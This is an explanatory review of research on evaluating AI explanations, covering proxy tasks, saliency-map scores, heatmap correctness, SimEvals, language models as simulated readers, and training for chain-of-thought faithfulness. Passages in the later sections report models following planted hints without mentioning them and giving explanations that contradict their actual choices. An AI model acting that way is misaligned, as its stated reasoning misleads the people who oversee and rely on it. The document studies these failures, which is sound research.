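A proxy task stands in for the decision that an explanation is supposed to support. Forward simulation is a popular proxy task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether its results carry over to decisions. Online participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and it judged 75% of the meals correctly.

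In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the actual task, 102 other people judged the meals. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, 19 saw only the answer and 18 had no AI. Everyone who saw explanations got a different kind in each half of the session. One kind showed four meals that the AI identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

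| Task and measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy: AI's answer predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy: people who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy: people who trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% |
| Actual: people who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Actual: people who trusted this AI more | 35% | 65% |
| Actual: right decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
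| Actual: right decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. Similar meals helped people catch the AI's mistakes, a difference of 15 percentage points (p = .01), but the proxy scores did not predict this. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The evidence against forward simulation is weaker than the evidence about preferences. Across all the meals, including those the AI got wrong, the two explanations led to about equally good decisions, just as they had led to about equally good predictions. The proxy task was also an odd test of understanding, because it told people the meal's true fat content. Comparing that number with the threshold would have matched the AI's answer 75% of the time, but participants matched it only 64% of the time. A version that hid the true answer and included more of the AI's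 mistakes might have shown the difference between the explanations.

Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is how much effort people make. Someone predicting the AI's answer has to study the explanation, but someone judging a meal can skip it and accept what the AI says. Participants in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding than the similar meals. The researchers suspect that people making real decisions avoided checking the lists and relied on the AI too much. They didn't measure how closely anyone read, so this is a guess.

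A small follow-up study fits the guess. Eleven people did the actual task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, though most were graduate students, who may have different preferences. If talking did change their behaviour, think-aloud studies probably show people reasoning more carefully than they normally would.

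### Preferring the explanation that hides mistakes

In the actual task, most people preferred and trusted the AI that showed ingredient lists, although they were worse at catching its mistakes. A designer relying on their ratings would have chosen the lists. Participants' ratings in Hase and Bansal's study were also a poor guide to how well people predicted a model's output. When people checked a model's reasoning, they found errors best in a layout other than the most popular one.

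Misleading explanations can also inflate ratings of trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid the bias than when truthful ones revealed it. In such a case, a high rating would indicate that the explanation had done harm.

Ratings measure whether people would want to use the system, which performance scores miss. An explanation won't help people who find it tiresome and are free to ignore it, so there is good reason to collect ratings alongside performance scores.

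### Maps that land on the right object

An automatic score needs no participants. For saliency maps, several popular scores use a box that a person has drawn around the object in the picture:

- **Pointing game:** the map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the box.
- **Intersection over union (IoU):** the area shared by the highlighted region and the box, divided by the total area they cover together.
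- **Localisation:** the map passes if a box drawn around its highlighted region has an IoU above 0.5 with the person's box.

If the highlighted region covers 60 grid squares, the person's box covers 80, and the two share 40, then the IoU is 40 ÷ (60 + 80 − 40) = 0.4.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, 2021) tested whether maps with better scores help people more. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. Others saw a map of what stands out in the photograph, made without using the classifier, or the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

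| What participants saw besides the label | Accuracy, everyday objects and animals | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and map unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The maps hardly affected how well people judged everyday objects, and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse at judging dog breeds. The researchers report that all three automatic scores correlated poorly with people's accuracy.

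These percentages come from a deliberately difficult mixture of photographs. A third had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the rest contained tiny changes designed to fool the classifier. If participants saw the three types equally often, someone who rejected every label would have scored 67%, more than any group scored on dogs. When Nguyen and colleagues used only ordinary photographs and weighted the results by how often each remaining type occurs in practice, people scored roughly 87% to 89% on everyday objects with a map, compared with 84.8% with confidence alone. But that range includes the maps unrelated to the classifier, so much of the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object.

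There are good reasons to expect a poor correlation. A map scores well when it highlights the object, but that doesn't show whether the label is right. The researchers could calculate the scores only for pictures the classifier had labelled correctly, while participants mostly had to spot wrong labels. A faithful map can also score badly. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a faithful map will highlight the snow, outside the box around the wolf.

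Another problem, according to Baer and colleagues, is that people often judged the labels correctly even when the map was poor, presumably because they could see for themselves what was in the picture. A better map could therefore improve their judgments only slightly. Baer and colleagues also note that Colin and colleagues found no clear link between faithfulness scores and people's predictions, and that Kares and colleagues found that which of three kinds of map was best depended on whether they were compared by ratings, human performance or automatic scores. In all of these studies, the maps differed in appearance and complexity as well as faithfulness, so any of those differences could have affected people's performance.

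### Varying correctness alone

Baer and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which only the correctness of the explanation varied. They generated wavy lines of 200 points from random steps and added a bump, 30 points long, at any position in each line. Lines with an upward bump were Class A, and lines with a downward bump were Class B. The random part of the line had peaks and valleys of about the same size as the bump, so the bump was hard to identify without help.

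The researchers told participants that an AI had sorted the lines, though they used no real model, and gave them a heatmap showing which part of each line the AI had supposedly used. One group saw fully correct heatmaps, which covered the bump. For the other groups, the researchers slid the heatmap sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area lay on the bump and the rest lay on meaningless wiggles beside it. Participants had to work out whether an upward or a downward bump meant Class A from 20 practice lines with feedback, because the heatmap didn't show this. They then predicted the AI's answer for 20 new lines, with a heatmap but no feedback, a test on which guessing would score 50%.

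| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower with 70% correctness than with 100% (by 14.6 points) or 85% (by 8.1 points). The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the true difference could be anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy was almost the same with 55% as with 70%, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more.

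Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold of correctness below which explanations stop helping people predict the AI, so making them worse changes little. A floor effect would explain the data just as well. At 70% correctness, people were only 4.4 points above guessing, so their accuracy could hardly fall further. The two earlier reductions in correctness lowered accuracy by 6.6 and 8.1 points, which looks like a steady decline until accuracy neared chance. An easier task, on which people with 70% correct heatmaps scored well above 50%, would help distinguish the two interpretations.

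Either way, the experiment shows that large errors in an explanation can ruin people's ability to predict a model, but not that a small improvement in a faithfulness score is worth having. The researchers calculated their sample size in advance, which few studies in this field do, yet 50 people per group weren't enough to settle whether 85% correct heatmaps are worse than 100% correct ones. Competing explanation methods may well differ by no more than that. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so a 55% correct heatmap could have no effect on people's predictions or make them worse.

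Individual results varied more than the averages show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, while many of the others did little better than guessing. With 70% or 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. The heatmaps' correctness seems to have determined how many people worked out how to use them. When asked what pattern the AI had used, 23 of the 200 participants described only the highlighting.

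Forward simulation also has a limit, because a prediction score measures whether people know what the model will do but not whether they know why. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one, such as the line's overall trend, and two said they had found none or described only the heatmap. Luck can't explain the scores of the last eleven, since someone guessing has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. They may have learned to associate the shape under the highlighting with a class without being able to describe the link, or they may have misunderstood the AI in a way that the test didn't expose.

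Participants also rated the explanations, but overall their ratings were only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.24 or less). The correlations were 0.28 to 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct and mostly close to zero when they contained errors, which is when a researcher would most need a warning. Of the people with 70% correct heatmaps, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they could barely predict it.

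### Training a program on what participants would see

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed a different shortcut called SimEvals. Instead of scoring the explanation directly, they train a program to do the participant's task. For the loan model, it would work like this:

1. Collect past applicants with their details, the explanation under test and the model's decision.
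2. Train a program to predict the decision from the details and the explanation.
3. Test it on new applicants.
4. Repeat with other explanations, and with none.

If the program does much better with attributions than without them, the attributions contain information useful for the task. People can't benefit from information that isn't there, so a researcher could drop the explanations that don't help the program and test the rest on people.

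The researchers compared such programs with people on three tasks. For forward simulation, they used Hase and Bansal's results on tabular data. For each of the other two tasks, they recruited 80 people, 20 per group. One task was to judge whether the model's output would rise if a particular input increased. The other was to judge whether someone had corrupted the training data by filling in missing ages with the average age. In the table, GAM stands for generalised additive model, which adds up a separate score for each input.

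| Task | Explanation | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| Predict the output | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| Predict the output | None | 82.3% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Anticipate a change | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| Anticipate a change | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| Anticipate a change | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
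| Anticipate a change | None | 55.6% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Spot corrupted data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| Spot corrupted data | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| Spot corrupted data | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| Spot corrupted data | None | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

Where the program did far better with one explanation than with another, people did too. LIME was the only explanation that helped people anticipate a change, and SHAP and GAM were the best for spotting corrupted data. This is encouraging for using the program as a screening test. But its scores are much too high to serve as estimates of people's scores, as Chen, Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. People scored 64% or 67% where the program scored perfectly.

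The first task is less convincing than it looks. The human scores appear to combine Hase and Bansal's forward and counterfactual tests, because the gains they imply for LIME and anchors match the combined gains that Hase and Bansal reported. The program also saw the explanation of each test case, but people in Hase and Bansal's forward test did not. With enough training, the program given LIME explanations scored 100%, possibly because the explanations revealed the answers.

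A trained program also makes different mistakes from people. Many readers would take a positive SHAP score to mean that raising the input would raise the output, which isn't necessarily true. Because the program is trained on the right answers, it learns to disregard a misleading cue, whereas people may keep being misled. Testing with a program can therefore show that an explanation is useless, but is less likely to show that it is harmful.

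*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied SimEvals to the fraud-detection experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues. SimEvals showed no difference between three explanation methods, and neither did the study with fraud analysts. This agreement is weak support for using simulated participants, because small samples made a difference hard to detect and both tests may have missed one. Rong and colleagues consider it unrealistic for now to replace people with such simulations, because biases and other human factors also affect decisions.

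### Language models as readers

A language model can take the participant's place without any special training. It reads the same instructions and explanation as a person would and predicts what another model will do. Mayne and colleagues used five language models in this way to test explanations that 18 models, including four of the five, had written about their own answers. The questions described a patient, employee or bank customer, or posed a moral dilemma, and required one of two answers. Each follow-up question changed at most two details. The researchers measured how much the explanations raised the readers' accuracy, and compared that gain with the largest one possible:

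normalised gain = gain ÷ (100% − accuracy without explanation)

Explanations from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 raised the readers' average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, about 35% of the possible 27.5-point gain. Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points. But between 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. Contrary to that explanation, it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

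This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the models' behaviour, but it doesn't show whether people would extract it. The form of the explanation also seems to make a large difference, even when a model is using it to make the predictions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth had GPT-5 mini predict how three smaller models would answer questions about a passage of text. The table shows how many points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5 mini's accuracy.

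| Explanation of the original answer | Gain for the three models (points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The most important sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| The most important sentence and words | 8 to 9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The most important evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | 2 |
| The most important words | −1 to 1 |

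Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have little to do with the model. In one example, the follow-up question asked when an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the reader had already read in the reasoning that the passage didn't mention that office, which practically gave away the answer.

Hong and Roth also simulated participants in a second way, by training a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one, with or without its explanations. The two simulations ranked results similarly for step-by-step reasoning, but their agreement was weak or negative for attribution-based explanations. Each correlation uses only six pairs of numbers, so the exact pattern means little. Still, if two simulations can disagree about the same explanations, at least one of them will disagree with people. Hong and Roth leave open how closely either matches human readers.

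### Planted hints and ordinary questions

Once researchers have an automatic score, they can train models to improve it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for writing reasoning that helped a second language model predict its answer to a changed question. In one version of the training, they planted hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and the second model had to work out whether the first would have answered differently without the hint. Before training, the first model often followed the hint without mentioning it. Afterwards, it might write that it would adjust its response to fit the user's opinion.

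The training raised the score by about 35 points with planted hints but only about 2 points with ordinary follow-up questions. The two numbers are in different units. The second is plain accuracy, while the first is a geometric mean:

G-mean = √(share of influential hints detected × share of harmless hints correctly cleared)

Suppose hints change 35% of a model's answers, and the reader never raises a false alarm. If the share of influential hints the reader detects rises from 25% to 81%, the G-mean rises 40 points, from 50% to 90%, but accuracy rises only from about 74% to 93%. So the real contrast is smaller than 35 against 2, but still large.

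Hints make an unusually easy test because there is one known cause, and the model only has to mention it. An answer to an ordinary question can have any number of causes, and on two of the four datasets the small improvement there came from more consistent answers, not more informative reasoning. Skills learned in one setting didn't transfer to the other. The method did little even for hints against an answer, where the score rose only from 53% to 57%. A researcher who tested explanations only with planted hints would judge them far too favorably.

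*Would this change your answer?*, by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, looks for causes of a model's behavior that nobody planted. Its program, CHIVE, has an AI agent read a model's responses to real users' prompts, pick out something odd and edit the prompt until it finds what caused it. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses did.

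The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools help a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, predict the effect of such edits. The first tool answers questions about the model's internal activity, the second describes that activity in sentences, and the third, a sparse autoencoder, lists the active features. Opus read the conversation with or without a tool and gave the probability that an edit would substantially change the behaviour. The score was the chance that Opus gave a higher probability to an edit that substantially changed the behaviour than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

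None of the tools helped. In 1,294 tests on Gemma 3, they changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings tried, and Opus did no better when it could consult them more often. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same result. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but the output of the tool that writes sentences linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The same kinds of tools had helped in auditing games, where a planted quirk tends to show up as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, whereas natural causes are usually in the prompt, where Opus could already read them.

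### Why a better reader gains less

An explanation can only improve predictions that the reader would otherwise get wrong. If a simulated loan officer already predicts 90% of the bank's decisions from experience, a perfect explanation can add at most 10 percentage points, compared with 35 for one that predicts 65%. The results Mayne and colleagues report for each of their five readers clearly show this pattern. The normalised gains in the table are approximate and calculated from the other columns.

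| Reader | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

The two strongest readers gained less than half as many points as the others from the same kind of explanation. They still gained less after normalisation, which is meant to correct for strong readers having less room to improve. Perhaps the explanations mostly help with the easier cases, which strong readers get right anyway. Some of the remaining cases are also impossible to predict, because a model may answer the same question differently on different attempts.

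Explanations also reduced weaker readers' bias toward predicting that the model's answer would change. When a follow-up question left the answer unchanged, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without an explanation and 20% with one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 17% and 12%. A person who tends to expect the same answer again doesn't have this bias, so they would not get this part of the gain.

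An explanation therefore has no single score that holds for all readers. A simulated study that uses a very capable language model could find that an explanation adds nothing, even though it would help a loan officer a great deal. A weak model could also mislead, since it may lack knowledge that every loan officer has. Choosing a model that matches people's accuracy without explanations would help but wouldn't be enough, because people and models with the same initial accuracy can use explanations very differently. In the earlier study by Hong and Roth, explanations raised students' accuracy by only 2 points and that of language models by far more.

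### What agreement with people would have to look like

Suppose the bank tests three explanations on loan officers and on a simulator, and measures how many points each adds to their accuracy in predicting the loan model:

| Explanation | Gain for loan officers | Gain for simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | +2 | +14 |
| Similar past applicants | +8 | +9 |
| Written reasons | +1 | +20 |

Both tests show that all three explanations help, but a bank relying on the simulator would choose the one that helps its officers least. A simulator can replace people only if it ranks explanations as people do. Three explanations are too few to establish that, because two unrelated rankings of three items match one time in six. SimEvals come closest to testing this, but they compared only three or four conditions per task, with small groups of people.

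Agreement among simulated readers is no substitute for testing with people. The five simulated readers used by Mayne and colleagues largely agreed on which models wrote the most helpful explanations, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They might agree because they are right about people, or because language models resemble one another.

A fair comparison would also give people and simulators the same cases, the same information and the same choice of answers, including any option to decline. Researchers would have to check individual cases as well as averages, especially those where an explanation misleads people, because a simulator that answers correctly despite a bad explanation will give it too high a score. People don't always agree with each other either, so the fair standard for a simulator is how well one group's results predict another's.

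All of this requires a large user study, which is the expense simulation is supposed to avoid. The study is worthwhile only if the agreement also holds for explanations and tasks it didn't include, and researchers would have to check the agreement again whenever they replaced the simulator with a newer model. Using a simulator to choose which explanations to test on people requires much less validation, since a mistake would mean missing a good candidate or wasting a group of participants on a poor one.
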